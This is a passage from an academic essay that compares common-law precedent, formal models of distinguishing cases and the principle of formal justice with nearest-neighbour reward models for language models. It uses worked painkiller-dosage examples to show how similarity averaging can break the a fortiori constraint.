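Lawyers use the court's reasoning to choose between such descriptions. Schauer and Spellman (2017), in *Analogy, Expertise, and Experience*, say that *Donoghue* depended largely on the fact that neither a consumer nor a retailer could have discovered the defect. An expert who knows this can see that the decision covers cars without having to compare a car with a bottle of ginger beer.

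Yet the reasoning sometimes allows more than one answer. In *Thinking Like a Lawyer*, Schauer imagines that lawyers for the car maker Buick might have resisted a comparison with *Donoghue* by arguing that a dealer can inspect a car before selling it, whereas a café cannot see into an opaque bottle.

### Precedent and analogy

Schauer (2008), in *Why Precedent in Law (and Elsewhere) Is Not Totally (or Even Substantially) About Analogy*, argues that it is a mistake to describe following precedent as a form of reasoning by analogy, as cognitive scientists often do. People choose an analogy from many candidates because it helps them reach a decision or persuade someone. For example, supporters of the 1991 war against Iraq compared Saddam Hussein to Hitler. They could about as plausibly have compared him to Idi Amin, a brutal dictator whose country the United States never fought, but that would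 not have helped their case.

A judge usually has no such choice with a binding precedent, which may require a result she would otherwise reject. Schauer's example is Justice Potter Stewart of the US Supreme Court, who dissented in *Griswold v. Connecticut* (1965) when the Court struck down a state law on contraceptives. Eight years later, in *Roe v. Wade*, he voted with the majority to strike down a ban on abortion. He still thought *Griswold* and similar precedents were mistaken, but he voted this way because he accepted them as binding. (The Court overruled *Roe* in 2022.) Schauer concedes that such deference is rare on the Supreme Court, where precedent does not settle most cases, and expects it to be more common in the federal appeals courts.

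Edward Levi, Gerald Postema and others nevertheless see precedent as analogical. In Levi's classic account, each judge must decide whether two cases are similar, but Levi doesn't explain how. In Stevens's more detailed version, the earlier court's opinion determines which features of the old case matter, and the new case must have a counterpart for every feature in the ratio. If it does, and there is no legally relevant difference, the judge must follow the precedent. This duty comes from the doctrine of precedent, which requires courts to treat legally identical cases in the same way, and not from the similarity itself.

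This seems a good answer to Schauer. His examples show that an analogy someone is free to choose binds no one, but they leave open whether a judge who is already under a duty can compare cases to find out what the duty requires. Stevens also thinks comparison helps judges, because it draws their attention to the best argument for following a precedent and to possible reasons for distinguishing it.

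Rigoni (2021), in *AA-RM Wrestling*, compares Stevens's account with John Horty's formal model, which builds on Lamond's idea of weighing reasons. The two are more alike than their labels suggest. Both start from features someone has already picked out as relevant or possibly relevant, and neither can take the raw text of a case as input.

The main difference is that an earlier case has one fixed meaning in Horty's model, while in Stevens's account the new case helps determine how the judge should read the old one. That flexibility takes more computation, because ten past cases with four acceptable readings each can be read together in over a million ways. Rigoni finds that Horty's model better explains how many decisions combine into a body of doctrine, and that Stevens's better explains how a judge chooses between readings. He does not conclude that either is better overall, and suggests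 that some judges may reason one way and some the other.

### Whether neighbours bind

A neighbour-based reward doesn't follow precedent on any of these accounts. The rule account requires a ratio, but a stored case has only a label or a score. Treating each stored case as a rule that covers every text within a certain distance of it doesn't solve this, because the people who labelled the case made no such rule. The developers chose the distance, and they use the same one for every case.

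Such a rule would also cover the wrong cases. If the trust decision were stored as a text with an embedding, a case in which the recipient paid the full price could be worded almost identically and so lie very close to it, despite falling outside the ratio. A case about a racehorse could meet all three conditions and lie much further away.

On the principle account, the program would need the justification for each outcome. The nearest equivalent is probably in the reward model, because training fits it to all the recorded preferences at once, just as Moore wants principles that fit all the past decisions. But he also wants those principles to justify the decisions, and training doesn't test for that. Looking up a few neighbours weakens the resemblance because it gives those cases extra weight.

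On Lamond's account, the program would need a record of what the earlier judge weighed. Someone who marked an answer about painkillers as good may have cared most about the dose and forgiven a clumsy explanation, but the label records neither. A program that has only the label cannot determine whether "infant" is a new fact that might change the balance.

On Lamond's account, a court must also treat each earlier decision as correct. RewardFusion does not consult the earlier decisions at all, and in the nearest-neighbour vote some of them can outvote others. Suppose a stored case identical to the new one is labelled "bad", and the next two nearest are labelled "good". A vote among the three returns "good". In court, a binding precedent on identical facts would decide the case, however many loosely similar cases had gone the other way.

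Evidence does work like this, because several reports can outweigh one. How developers choose these methods also suggests that they treat neighbours as evidence. Shen and colleagues chose RewardFusion's threshold by its results, and if the method had worked best with no neighbours, they would have had no reason to include any. The neighbours therefore have theoretical authority at most.

One of Rigoni's examples is very close to a nearest-neighbour vote. A man slips on an icy pavement outside a business and sues. Two earlier cases are relevant, but the ratio of each includes a fact that is missing from the new case, so neither binds the court. The new case shares three features with the case the injured person won and four with the case the business won, so counting similarities favours the business.

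Rigoni objects that simply counting similarities gives each one equal weight. If it matters a lot that the ice covered the whole width of the pavement, the case with three shared features may be the better guide. He adds that judges in this position might reasonably set similarity aside and use moral reasoning or policy. So the legal procedure most like a neighbour vote is an option only when precedent no longer binds the judge, and even then its use is open to dispute.

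A neighbour vote may still predict people's verdicts well, but predicting decisions is different from following them as precedents. Rigoni mentions a program that predicts rulings of the European Court of Human Rights and explains its predictions with lists of frequent words, such as "prison", "visit", "food" and "overcrowding". We would learn little from its success about how the judges reasoned.

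### A formula that cannot be disobeyed

The strongest opposing argument is that a fixed formula constrains more tightly than any legal doctrine, because it has no step for distinguishing or overruling. In the earlier example of an adult dose recommended for an infant, two neighbours turned the reward model's negative score into a positive one, which looks like the constraint Schauer describes. It also seems to pass Stevens's less demanding test, under which a precedent constrains if its existence influences the reasoning, even when the outcome stays the same.

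However, evidence can reverse a verdict too. The Tenth Circuit judge might lean towards one side in a securities case, read what the Second Circuit decided and rule for the other. The two kinds of authority differ when someone becomes convinced that the earlier decision was wrong. A decision treated as evidence then loses its force, but a binding precedent does not, which is why Stewart followed *Griswold*. The formula goes on using a wrong label until developers discover the mistake, but they can then correct the label or delete the case, and it would be odd to object that the label was binding.

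Strictness is also different from obligation. Schauer points out that a duty can be real without being absolute. A promise to meet someone for lunch is an obligation, even though a relative's sudden illness would override it. A judge can likewise fail in her duty to follow precedent, or have a good enough reason to depart from it, while a program that is only carrying out a calculation can do neither.

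How strictly a precedent binds a neighbour-based reward model depends on the developers' settings, not on the earlier cases. If the developers change the number of neighbours from three to five, a case that used to decide the result may be outvoted, even though nobody has reconsidered it.

Developers could give recorded outcomes practical authority by adopting a policy of keeping past verdicts in force even after they come to disagree with them. They might do this so that users who ask the same thing in different months get the same treatment. The policy would bind the developers much as precedent binds judges. Neither RewardFusion nor MemReward requires such a policy, and whether it would be a good one depends on the reasons for repeating decisions that may be wrong.

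### Caputo on alignment and adjudication

Caputo (2025), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares courts and AI more broadly. Jurisprudence, in his sense, studies how judges should decide cases, and alignment is the work of getting AI systems to act on human values. Both fields try to shape the future decisions of powerful actors, and both must do so with language written before the cases arose.

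Caputo likens precedent to training data. A language model extends patterns in past text to a new request, as a judge extends past decisions to a new dispute. In both settings, the past text or decisions may support several answers. Judges then turn to considerations such as justice and policy, and developers train their models towards values such as helpfulness and fairness.

He also pairs Dworkin's emphasis on principles with Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to follow a written list of principles. He pairs the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's view of law as reasoning by analogy with case-based alignment, in which researchers use collections of example cases to guide a model. Neighbour-based rewards belong with the case-based methods.

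The comparison is convincing about the problem the two fields share, how to guide decisions in situations nobody foresaw, but it fits precedent itself less well. In a footnote, Caputo quotes the legal scholar Patrick Atiyah, who held that the core of a system of precedent is that judges must sometimes follow decisions they disagree with. Training data normally shapes whatever views a language model has, so there is no earlier opinion for it to override.

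Developers also often want their models to depart from the data. Caputo's example is a request for which the most probable response would be a recipe for anthrax. Developers try to prevent that answer without needing to distinguish or overrule anything first.

Another of Caputo's footnotes suggests a closer legal parallel for neighbour-based rewards. Under *jurisprudence constante*, a doctrine in some civil-law systems, a single decision does not bind later courts, but a long series of similar decisions can acquire something like the force of precedent. In a large nearest-neighbour vote, likewise, one label counts for little, but a consistent run of labels usually decides the result. Caputo leaves the idea for others to explore. But lawyers can read the decisions in such a series to check that they answer the same legal question, while an embedding search checks only that the texts are close.

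## Distinguishing: when a difference between cases may change the outcome

A common-law court can depart from even a long run of similar decisions because of a single relevant difference, such as the loan in the trust example. But the judge may not rely on just any difference. Researchers in AI and law have precisely defined the limits on distinguishing, so we can check whether an average over neighbours respects them.

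### The limits on distinguishing

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two formal limits on distinguishing. The later court's ruling must keep every factor in the earlier ratio and add at least one more, where a factor is a feature of a case that favours one outcome. The new ruling must also still support the result of the earlier case.

The loan ruling meets both conditions, because it adds reliance on the gift to the three facts in the old ratio, and the first recipient had not relied on her gift. A ruling that recipients may keep trust property if they act in good faith would fail, because the first recipient acted in good faith and would have won under it. It would also break Lamond's rule that a court can't distinguish a precedent using a fact already present in it.

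The two formal limits alone would still let a judge avoid following a precedent because of a trivial difference. For example, someone may have set up the trust in the earlier case deliberately, while the law implied the trust in the new case. Lamond's requirement that the difference strengthen the argument against the earlier result prevents this, but the judge must then assess how strong the reasons are.

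### The factor-based model

In 2011 Horty turned Lamond's idea into a formal model, usually called the reason model, and developed it with Trevor Bench-Capon in 2012. The definitions below follow Mullins (2026), *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*.

Write $s$ for one outcome and $\bar{s}$ for the other. Every factor favours one of them. A fact situation $X$ is the set of factors present in a dispute, and $X^s$ is the part of it that favours $s$. A reason is a set of factors that all favour the same outcome. A case has three parts:

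$$c = \langle X, R, s \rangle, \quad \text{with } R \subseteq X^s$$

Here $R$ is the reason the court gave for outcome $s$, and it corresponds to the ratio. It contains only factors that favour the winning side, but not necessarily all of them.

A decision creates a priority ordering on reasons. If $U$ is a reason for the losing side and $V$ is a reason for the winning side, then

$$U <_c V \quad \text{exactly when} \quad U \subseteq X^{\bar{s}} \ \text{ and } \ R \subseteq V$$

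The court found that $R$ outweighed all of the losing side's factors in that case. So $R$, and any larger reason that contains it, also outweighs any subset of those factors.

A case base is a collection of precedents, and its ordering of reasons includes every priority that any of its cases creates. It is inconsistent if it ranks two reasons each above the other. A later court starting from a consistent case base may make any decision that keeps it consistent. If every such decision favours the same side, precedent requires that outcome.

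The a fortiori constraint is simpler, because it uses only facts and outcomes. A new situation $Y$ is at least as strong for $s$ as an old situation $X$ if

$$X^s \subseteq Y^s \quad \text{and} \quad Y^{\bar{s}} \subseteq X^{\bar{s}}$$

If the earlier court decided $X$ for $s$, and $Y$ has all the factors in favour of $s$ that $X$ had and no new ones against it, the later court must decide $Y$ for $s$ too. Researchers call this the result model. It is equivalent to the reason model if every court's reason includes all the factors on the winning side. Larger reasons apply to fewer new cases, so this a fortiori constraint binds less often than the reason model's.

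### Two painkiller questions

Suppose people mark answers about painkillers as good or bad, using these factors:

| Factor | Meaning | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| $g_1$ | The answer states a dose | Good |
| $g_2$ | The answer states the daily maximum | Good |
| $g_3$ | The answer is in plain language | Good |
| $b_1$ | The answer does not say when to see a doctor | Bad |
| $b_2$ | The patient is an infant and the dose is for adults | Bad |

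The precedent is a question about an adult. The answer has $g_1$, $g_2$, $g_3$ and $b_1$, and the person judging it marked it good because it states the dose and the daily maximum. The reason is therefore $\{g_1, g_2\}$, which the decision ranks above $\{b_1\}$.

The next question is about a grown man. The answer again states the dose and the daily maximum and leaves out when to see a doctor, but it is clumsily written, so its factors are $g_1$, $g_2$ and $b_1$. To mark it bad, a judge could cite only $b_1$, which would rank $\{b_1\}$ above $\{g_1, g_2\}$. That contradicts the precedent, so she must mark the answer good. The a fortiori constraint alone would have let her mark it either way, because this answer lacks the first answer's plain language and so is weaker.

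Now suppose someone asks about an infant, and the answer gives the adult dose. This case has all the factors of the precedent plus $b_2$. The judge may mark the answer bad and give $\{b_2\}$ as her reason, since no earlier decision has weighed that factor, but she still can't give $\{b_1\}$ as her reason.

The model also lets her mark the infant answer good, because the precedent does not settle the case. She has to use her own knowledge to see that the answer is dangerous. Once she marks it bad for reason $\{b_2\}$, that reason outranks $\{g_1, g_2, g_3\}$, and later judges can no longer approve an adult dose for an infant on the basis of those three factors.

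The model is less helpful with trivial differences. It excludes features that are not factors, such as the user's name, but it does not weigh a new factor against the old ones. If a spelling mistake counts as a factor for "bad", a single mistake lets the judge depart from the precedent about the adult.

A precedent is even easier to distinguish when the list of factors is long. With 26 factors there are $2^{26}$, or about 67 million, possible descriptions of a case. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) points out that a judge bound only by the a fortiori constraint could then nearly always find a distinguishing factor. It proposes dividing each case into issues and applying precedent to each issue separately. One issue depends on only two factors and so has four possible descriptions, and fewer than 150 precedents would settle every issue. In the painkiller example, safety and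 writing could be separate issues, so a spelling mistake would not affect the judgment about whether the dose is safe.

### Narrowing rules and respecting priorities

The encyclopedia's two limits describe a court that narrows an earlier rule, while the reason model describes a court that respects an earlier ranking of reasons. Horty proved in *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* (2015) that two such models of precedent are equivalent.

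Suppose there is only one precedent, and its rule is that $R$ leads to $s$. A new case also contains $R$, but the judge wants to decide it for $\bar{s}$ because of reason $V$. If she thinks in terms of rules, she narrows the old rule to "$R$ leads to $s$, unless $V$". The narrower rule still supports the old result if some part of $V$ was missing from the old case. If she thinks in terms of priorities, her decision contradicts the precedent only if all of $V$ was present in the old case, because the earlier court then ranked $R$ above $V$. The two tests therefore allow the same decisions.

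In the painkiller example, the exception "unless the answer does not say when to see a doctor" would reverse the decision about the adult, but the exception "unless the patient is an infant and the dose is for adults" would not.

Horty concludes that courts are best understood as building a shared ranking of reasons, each adding to it as cases arise. This also makes the formal limits look less arbitrary, since they are needed to preserve earlier courts' rankings. Horty (2025) develops the theory at book length, as an account of how earlier decisions can constrain later courts while leaving them free to respond to new situations.

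Mullins raises a difficulty for the model. Courts also avoid precedents by pointing to a fact that was present in the old case and is missing from the new one. Suppose a court rules that an airline discriminated against a passenger by refusing to carry her dog, and gives as its reason that the dog was an assistance animal. The dog was also on a leash, but the court did not give that as a reason. A later court, faced with an assistance dog off its leash, might reinterpret the first decision as covering only assistance animals on leashes.

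If courts may always reinterpret the reason for a precedent, they can enlarge it until it includes every factor on the winning side. Mullins proves that the reason model then becomes equivalent to the result model, and the reasons courts give no longer constrain anyone. He therefore treats such reinterpretation as a limited form of overruling, which needs its own justification.

One could instead treat "not on a leash" as a new factor in the airline's favour. That works here, but the absence of a factor does not always help the other side. In a trade secrets dispute, for example, evidence that the defendant bribed an employee helps the plaintiff, but the absence of bribery does not help the defendant.

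Most stored labels in reward modelling come without reasons, so the dispute between the two models of precedent hardly arises there. Even with a full list of factors, labels without reasons could support only the weaker a fortiori constraint.

### How HYPO and CATO argue about differences

Programs that compare cases by their legally important features are much older than reward models. *Case-based reasoning and law* (Rissland, Ashley and Branting, 2005) describes HYPO, which Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley developed in the 1980s, as the first of these to reason with actual legal precedents. HYPO dealt with trade secrets and described cases by dimensions, which are features that can strengthen or weaken a claim by degrees. One dimension was how often the plaintiff had disclosed the supposed secret, with more disclosures making the claim weaker.

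HYPO retrieves relevant precedents, sorts them by how closely they bear on the new dispute and picks the best ones for each side. It then produces a three-step argument in which one side cites a precedent, the other distinguishes it or cites a different case, and the first side replies. HYPO can also alter the facts to show how each side's argument would change.

CATO, a later program by Vincent Aleven and Ashley, used 26 factors and a hierarchy that linked them to more general legal reasons. The hierarchy helps show whether a difference matters. Suppose the plaintiff cites a precedent in which the defendant bribed an employee, and the new case involves no bribe. The new defendant can emphasise this difference by arguing that the bribe showed dishonest conduct. But if they got the trade secret by deception, the plaintiff can downplay the difference, because deception is dishonest too.

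*Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025) uses these moves to define a significant distinction as one that one side can emphasise and the other cannot downplay. The difference between the adult and the infant would qualify because it affects whether the answer could injure someone, and nothing in the precedent raises the same concern. If one answer uses the drug's brand name and the other its generic name, the difference is easy to downplay, since both names identify the drug.

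CATO comes closer to answering the trivial-difference objection than the reason model does, but the result depends on how experts build its hierarchy. It was also designed to teach law students to argue, and in a controlled experiment it did so as well as an accomplished human instructor. It could interpret the same case differently depending on which side it was arguing for, so finding a good distinction did not settle who should win.

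### Precedents that conflict

The reason model assumes that the existing precedents are consistent. If they already contradict each other, no decision can make the whole collection consistent, and the original definition would forbid every outcome. Canavotto studied a remedy that Horty had suggested, in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* (2022). If $\text{inc}(\Gamma)$ is the set of contradictions in case base $\Gamma$, a court may add a decision $c$ as long as

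$$\text{inc}(\Gamma \cup \{c\}) \subseteq \text{inc}(\Gamma)$$

The court may leave existing contradictions between precedents in place but must not create new ones. Canavotto proves that at least one decision is always permissible under this rule, so precedent never requires both outcomes at once. The rule is also practical to apply. With 26 factors, checking every pair of opposing reasons would take $2^{26}$ comparisons, but Canavotto found a method in which the number of comparisons depends on the number of stored cases instead. For a decision in favour of one side, it needs at most one comparison for each precedent that went the other way and two for each that went the same way.

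Other researchers use the structure of the court system. *When Precedents Clash* (2024) resolves conflicts by the rank of the court and the date of the decision. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) also covers overruled precedents and those decided in ignorance of binding law. *Rule-based Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) adds court rank and time to a model with a hierarchy of factors. A reward model's developers could likewise rank a pharmacist's label above a casual user's, which an average weighted by cosine similarity does not do.

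Precedents can also conflict because the cases are poorly described. Morello and Ciabattoni, in *A Bayesian View of the Result Model* (2025), give an example from American cases about whether police had grounds to detain a driver on suspicion of carrying drugs. One factor was that the vehicle's contents suggested drugs. Some courts ruled for the prosecution on this factor alone, while others ruled for the driver even though other suspicious factors were also present. The case texts show that the factor stood for strong signs in the first group, such as a powerful smell of marijuana, and for weaker ones in the second, such as syringes. Morello and Ciabattoni add that judges have different values, and that the same judge may decide borderline cases differently on different days.

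With Morgan Gray, they then tested several ways of predicting the outcomes of 201 of these cases in *The Result Model under Inconsistent Knowledge* (2025). All 18 factors favoured the prosecution. A precedent won by the prosecution therefore applied if the new case had all the precedent's factors, and a precedent won by the driver applied if the new case had no additional factors. The table shows macro-F1 scores averaged over 30 random divisions of the cases. Macro-F1 weights both outcomes equally, and a perfect score is 1. Where a method gave no prediction, the researchers recorded a predicted win for the prosecution, the more common outcome.

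| Method | Cases decided (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Predict only if all applicable precedents agree | 69 | 0.733 |
| Majority vote of applicable precedents | 83 | 0.751 |
| Weigh applicable precedents by reliability | 86 | 0.754 |
| Random forest (standard machine learning) | 100 | 0.740 |

The differences are small, so the test is better evidence that rules based on precedent can match a standard method than that they beat it.

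In one case, a majority vote among precedents gave the wrong outcome. An officer had cited the driver's nervousness, refusal to consent to a search and suspicious answers, plus one factor recorded as "other". A precedent with exactly the same four factors had been decided for the driver. Two precedents with fewer factors had been decided for the prosecution, so they also applied. The vote was two to one for the prosecution, but the court had ruled for the driver.

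The reliability method predicted this case correctly. It estimates how far to trust each precedent by counting how often courts reached the same outcome in other cases to which it applied. It also drops any precedent that a stronger one makes redundant, and here it dropped one of the two prosecution precedents.

### An average that breaks the a fortiori constraint

Unlike the majority vote in that test, a nearest-neighbour method does not exclude precedents that do not apply. It can violate the a fortiori constraint even when the stored cases are consistent.

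Suppose a new question is about an infant, and the answer gives the adult dose and the daily maximum but does not say when to see a doctor. Its factors are $g_1$, $g_2$, $b_1$ and $b_2$. The program has four stored cases, with these invented similarities:

| Stored case | Factors | Label | Similarity to new case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult A | $g_1, g_2, b_1$ | Good (1) | 0.98 |
| Adult B | $g_1, g_2, g_3$ | Good (1) | 0.97 |
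| Adult C | $g_1, g_2, g_3, b_1$ | Good (1) | 0.97 |
| Infant | $g_1, g_2, g_3, b_2$ | Bad (0) | 0.96 |

The new answer has the stored infant answer's only factor for "bad", adds another, and has no new factor for "good". It is therefore at least as strong a case for "bad", and the a fortiori constraint requires that label. None of the adult cases requires the opposite, because the new case has $b_2$ and they don't. The similarity-weighted average is

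$$\frac{0.98 + 0.97 + 0.97 + 0}{0.98 + 0.97 + 0.97 + 0.96} = \frac{2.92}{3.88} \approx 0.75$$

With a cutoff of one half, the program marks the answer good. If it used only the three nearest neighbours, it would not find the infant case, and the average would be 1.

The example does not depend on carefully chosen numbers. The average exceeds one half whenever the approving neighbours have more total weight than the binding case. When all the similarities are close to 1, two look-alikes are enough to outweigh it. Even if the new case were identical to the stored infant case (a similarity of 1), the average would fall only to 0.74. RewardFusion can fail in the same way, as the earlier infant example showed.

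Giving closer neighbours more weight, by raising every similarity to a higher power, would strengthen the wrong verdict in this example because the adult cases are closer to the new case than the infant case is. If the stored infant case were identical to the new one, raising every similarity to the 42nd power would be just enough for it to outweigh the three adult cases.

A better remedy is to store more questions about infants. The average would be correct if enough of them were nearby to outweigh the questions about adults, whereas a court needs only one precedent. The model would also need another set of stored cases for patients with liver disease, and another for patients allergic to the drug.

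Averaging has an advantage when labels are unreliable. If someone had marked the stored infant answer bad by mistake, the a fortiori constraint would extend that mistake to every stronger case, whereas in an average the other labels would outweigh it. The example shows that averaging can violate precedent, not that it is inaccurate overall.

### The effect of one word on similarity

Similarities as high as those in the example are realistic because a single word contributes little to the embedding of a long text. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a program embeds a text by averaging the vectors of its $n$ words, and suppose these vectors all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Now replace one word with a new word whose vector is at right angles to all the rest. The two texts still share $n - 1$ vectors, so their cosine similarity is

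$$\frac{n-1}{n}$$

Swapping "adult" for "infant" in a question and answer totalling 60 words gives a similarity of 0.983. With the same swap, any text of more than 20 words would stay above 0.95, the threshold for RewardFusion. The vectors for "adult" and "infant" are probably somewhat similar, since both words describe people by age. If their cosine similarity were 0.5, the similarity for the 60-word text would rise to 0.992.

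Real embedding networks compute each word's vector from its context, so changing one word also changes the other words' vectors, and the actual similarity may be higher or lower. Still, the two contradictory sentences about grant funding described earlier had a similarity of 0.98, which is in the same range.

In the factor-based model, changing "adult" to "infant" adds the factor $b_2$ however long the answer is, and that factor alone lets a judge depart from the adult precedent.

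### What a neighbour method would need

To distinguish the infant case, a program would need to know which factors each stored case contains and which outcome each factor favours. It could then apply the a fortiori constraint. To apply the reason model, which is stronger, it would also need the reason for each recorded outcome. People who label answers could supply these reasons by marking the factors that decided each outcome, though this would take extra work.

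Such a program would first identify the factors in a new answer and then check which stored cases are binding. If those cases required an outcome, the program would return it; otherwise, it could fall back on the reward model's own score. An embedding search could still narrow down the cases to check, although it might miss a binding one.

Choosing the factors takes a lot of work. CATO's 26 factors cover only trade secrets, and legal experts had to extract them from descriptions of cases. People ask chatbots about almost everything, so no list of that size would be enough. Each factor must also favour the same outcome every time. Brevity can't be a factor across all questions, because a short answer may suit someone who wants a quick fact but not someone who needs instructions. A factor that is too broad can also create false contradictions, as in the drug cases.

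Whoever describes the cases can also strongly influence the result. Rigoni warns that because people often convert legal cases into factors by hand, a researcher could "rig the game" in favour of a preferred model. Developers could do the same with a reward model, perhaps without meaning to, by leaving out factors that count against the answers they like.

A person or program must then detect the factors in each new text. This is easiest when the facts arrive in a standard form, as *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* notes about applications for welfare benefits. In the early 2000s, Stefanie Brüninghaus and Ashley built SMILE, a program that learned to find factors in prose descriptions of legal cases. Researchers now prompt language models to do this. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (2026) investigates whether a simple classifier can detect each of CATO's factors from a language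 model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading a text.

Detection can fail in the same cases where an embedding fails. A parent may write "my eight-month-old" or "my little one" instead of "infant", and the program must also recognise that the dose is for adults. If it misses $b_2$, it will treat the adult precedent as binding and approve the answer. The mistake would at least be easier to find, because a person checking the recorded factors could see that $b_2$ was missing.

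## Formal justice: why like cases should be treated alike

A program that applied the a fortiori constraint to stored labels would repeat some wrong labels, much as judges follow some precedents they consider mistaken. Most people would first justify this by saying that like cases should be treated alike. Philosophers call this principle formal justice because it does not specify what makes cases alike or how to treat them.

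The idea goes back to Aristotle. According to *Precedent and Justice* (2011), he defined justice as proportionate equality, meaning that people should be treated equally to the extent that they are equal. In the *Politics*, he adds that the equality must be of the right kind. For example, the best flutes should go to the best players, not to those of the noblest birth. In a 1945 essay, the Belgian philosopher Chaïm Perelman collected six rival ideas of justice, including giving to each according to their work, their needs or their rank. He observed that all six require treating members of the same essential category in the same way, and differ only in the categories they use. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart stated the rule as treating like cases alike and different cases differently. He called it an empty form until someone settles which resemblances and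 differences are relevant.

### From formal justice to precedent

The argument from this principle to following precedent has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Like cases should be treated alike.
2. The present case is like an earlier one in all relevant respects.
3. The court decided the earlier case for one side and can no longer change that result.
4. Therefore, the court should decide the present case for the same side.

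Lyons (1985) points out in *Formal Justice and Judicial Precedent* that if the argument were sound, courts would have some reason, though not always a decisive one, to follow every precedent, however regrettable. This is because none of its premises requires the earlier decision to have been right.

Lyons considers two readings of the first premise and concludes that neither supports the argument. The purely formal reading is too easy to satisfy, because a court that departs from an old decision can always name some difference between the cases, and a general rule based on that difference treats like cases alike by its own standard. The other reading, moral consistency, requires anyone who judges one case to judge like cases the same way. But a judge who now thinks the first decision was wrong can be consistent by withdrawing her approval of it.

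The third premise usually holds for courts but usually fails for developers. A court generally can't reopen the earlier case, because the time for appeal has passed or the winner has relied on the result. But if two equivalent answers are labelled "good" and "bad", developers can correct whichever label is wrong, even if it is the older one. Formal justice may give them a reason to make the labels match, but no reason to favour the older one.

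### The charge of emptiness

The second premise assumes that we can tell which cases are alike. In *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982), the legal scholar Westen argued that this requires values from outside the principle, and that once we have those values the principle is superfluous. In the painkiller example, someone who knows that an adult dose can harm an infant already knows that the answer deserves a low score when the patient is an infant. Without that knowledge, they can't tell whether the adult and infant cases are alike, so the principle doesn't help them.

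Schauer argues in *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike* that a system of precedent deems some different decisions and events to be alike because doing so serves other goals. If he is right, courts sometimes follow precedent even when the second premise is false, so formal justice can't be their whole reason for following it.

Chemerinsky (1983) replied in *In Defense of Equality* that Westen had proved only the obvious point that equality is insufficient by itself. He argued that we still need the principle because no other concept establishes that treating people differently matters. Westen (1983) answered in *The Meaning of Equality in Law, Science, Math, and Morals* that emptiness is part of what equality means, and that people become confused when they overlook this.

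For reward models, Westen seems right that the principle doesn't determine what score an answer deserves, but comparing cases can still reveal mistakes. If a reward model gives the same answer 2.0 for one wording of a question and −1.0 for an exact paraphrase, at least one score is wrong, even if we don't know which. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues apply a similar idea to machine learning in *What’s Individual About Individual Fairness?* (2025), arguing that fairness should depend on comparisons and that any failure to treat individuals fairly should leave finite evidence. The two wordings and their scores would be such evidence, but they would not show that the older score, or the average of the two, is correct.

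### Why one mistake does not justify another

In *Precedent and Fairness*, Perry (2023) separates two versions of the first premise. The strong version is that once you have treated one case in some way, fairness requires you to treat a like case the same way. The weak version applies only if you treated the first case correctly.

The strong version would justify following every precedent, but it has absurd results. It implies that if a court has wrongly executed an innocent person, fairness requires executing the next innocent person in the same position. Adding that other reasons could outweigh fairness here doesn't help because, as Perry argues, the first execution provides no reason at all for the second.

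One might limit the strong version to cases where the first person was treated better than they deserved. Perry replies that this would leave most civil disputes untouched, since an undeserved win for one side is an undeserved loss for the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also argues that a lucky first litigant never deserved the result, though they may be entitled to keep it because legal proceedings have to end somewhere. If the first litigant was treated worse than they deserved, the remedy is an appeal, a pardon or compensation, since a second unjust result would not repair the first.

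In *Foolish Consistency* (1996), Peters argues more generally that consistency has value only for its consequences, and that no court should decide a case unjustly for the sake of consistency alone. He argues that the usual statement of equality amounts to the tautology that people entitled to equal treatment are entitled to equal treatment. He does find a version with real content, on which the way one person was treated is itself a reason to treat another the same way. But he rejects it because it leads to injustice and because ordinary justice explains equally well what is wrong in the cases that seem to support it.

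Formal justice has more force where there is no single right answer. Marmor (2004), in *Should Like Cases Be Treated Alike?*, thinks the principle makes a difference of its own only in these cases, because where reasons settle the outcome, the same reasons will settle it again in a like case. His example is an armed robber whose crime would justify anything from eight to twelve years in prison. One court sentences him to ten years, and a second robber, whose case is the same in every relevant respect, gets twelve. The second robber can't complain that twelve years is too long for the crime, but he can ask why he should serve two years more than the first.

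The encyclopedia's example is someone who innocently buys stolen goods. Some legal systems let the buyer keep the goods and others return them to the original owner, who is also innocent and whose case may have equal merit. Once a court has chosen between them, equality is a reason for later courts to choose the same way. This argument does not extend to repeating mistakes, because the first court in the example did not make one.

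### Fairness as a tiebreaker

Perry nevertheless defends following some precedents that a court believes are wrong, and does so using only the weak version. The court's belief may itself be mistaken. Suppose the present court and the earlier one disagree about two indistinguishable cases. Write $P_{\text{now}}$ and $P_{\text{then}}$ for the probabilities that each court's view is correct, $C$ for the value of a correct decision and $F$ for the additional value of a fair one. The court should follow the precedent if

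$$P_{\text{now}}\,C < P_{\text{then}}\,(C + F)$$

The fairness term $F$ appears only on the right-hand side of the condition, because a court that departs from precedent can decide correctly but cannot match an earlier correct decision. If the two courts are equally reliable, the probabilities cancel and the condition becomes $F > 0$.

Perry compares this to choosing between two closed boxes, one of which contains $100. If someone offers a $50 bonus for finding the money in the right-hand box, that box has an expected value of $75 and the other $50. The bonus settles the choice, even though it pays out only if the right-hand box was the correct choice anyway.

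The two courts are often about equally reliable when they are the same institution a few years apart. In Perry's main example, the US Supreme Court struck down a Texas abortion restriction in 2016 and a nearly identical Louisiana law in 2020. Seven of the eight judges in the first case also heard the second, and the Court took seventeen weeks over each. The argument weakens if the later court has better evidence or more time, which fits the kinds of reasons courts give for overruling. But with probabilities of 0.6 for the present court and 0.4 for the earlier one, the present court should still follow precedent if fairness is worth more than half as much as correctness.

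One might object that the later court seems to have an advantage even if the judges and facts are the same. It has read the earlier court's reasoning and still disagrees, whereas the earlier court never heard the later court's objections. Perry's argument is therefore most convincing when the judges have learned nothing new and have only changed their minds.

The argument applies less well to rewards. A court has to rule for one side, but a reward is a number, so a program with two equally reliable scores for equivalent answers can average them instead of using a tiebreaker. Averaging may improve accuracy. It is also unclear who would receive the fairness that $F$ measures, because a low score can't wrong an answer.

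### Expectations, predictability and users

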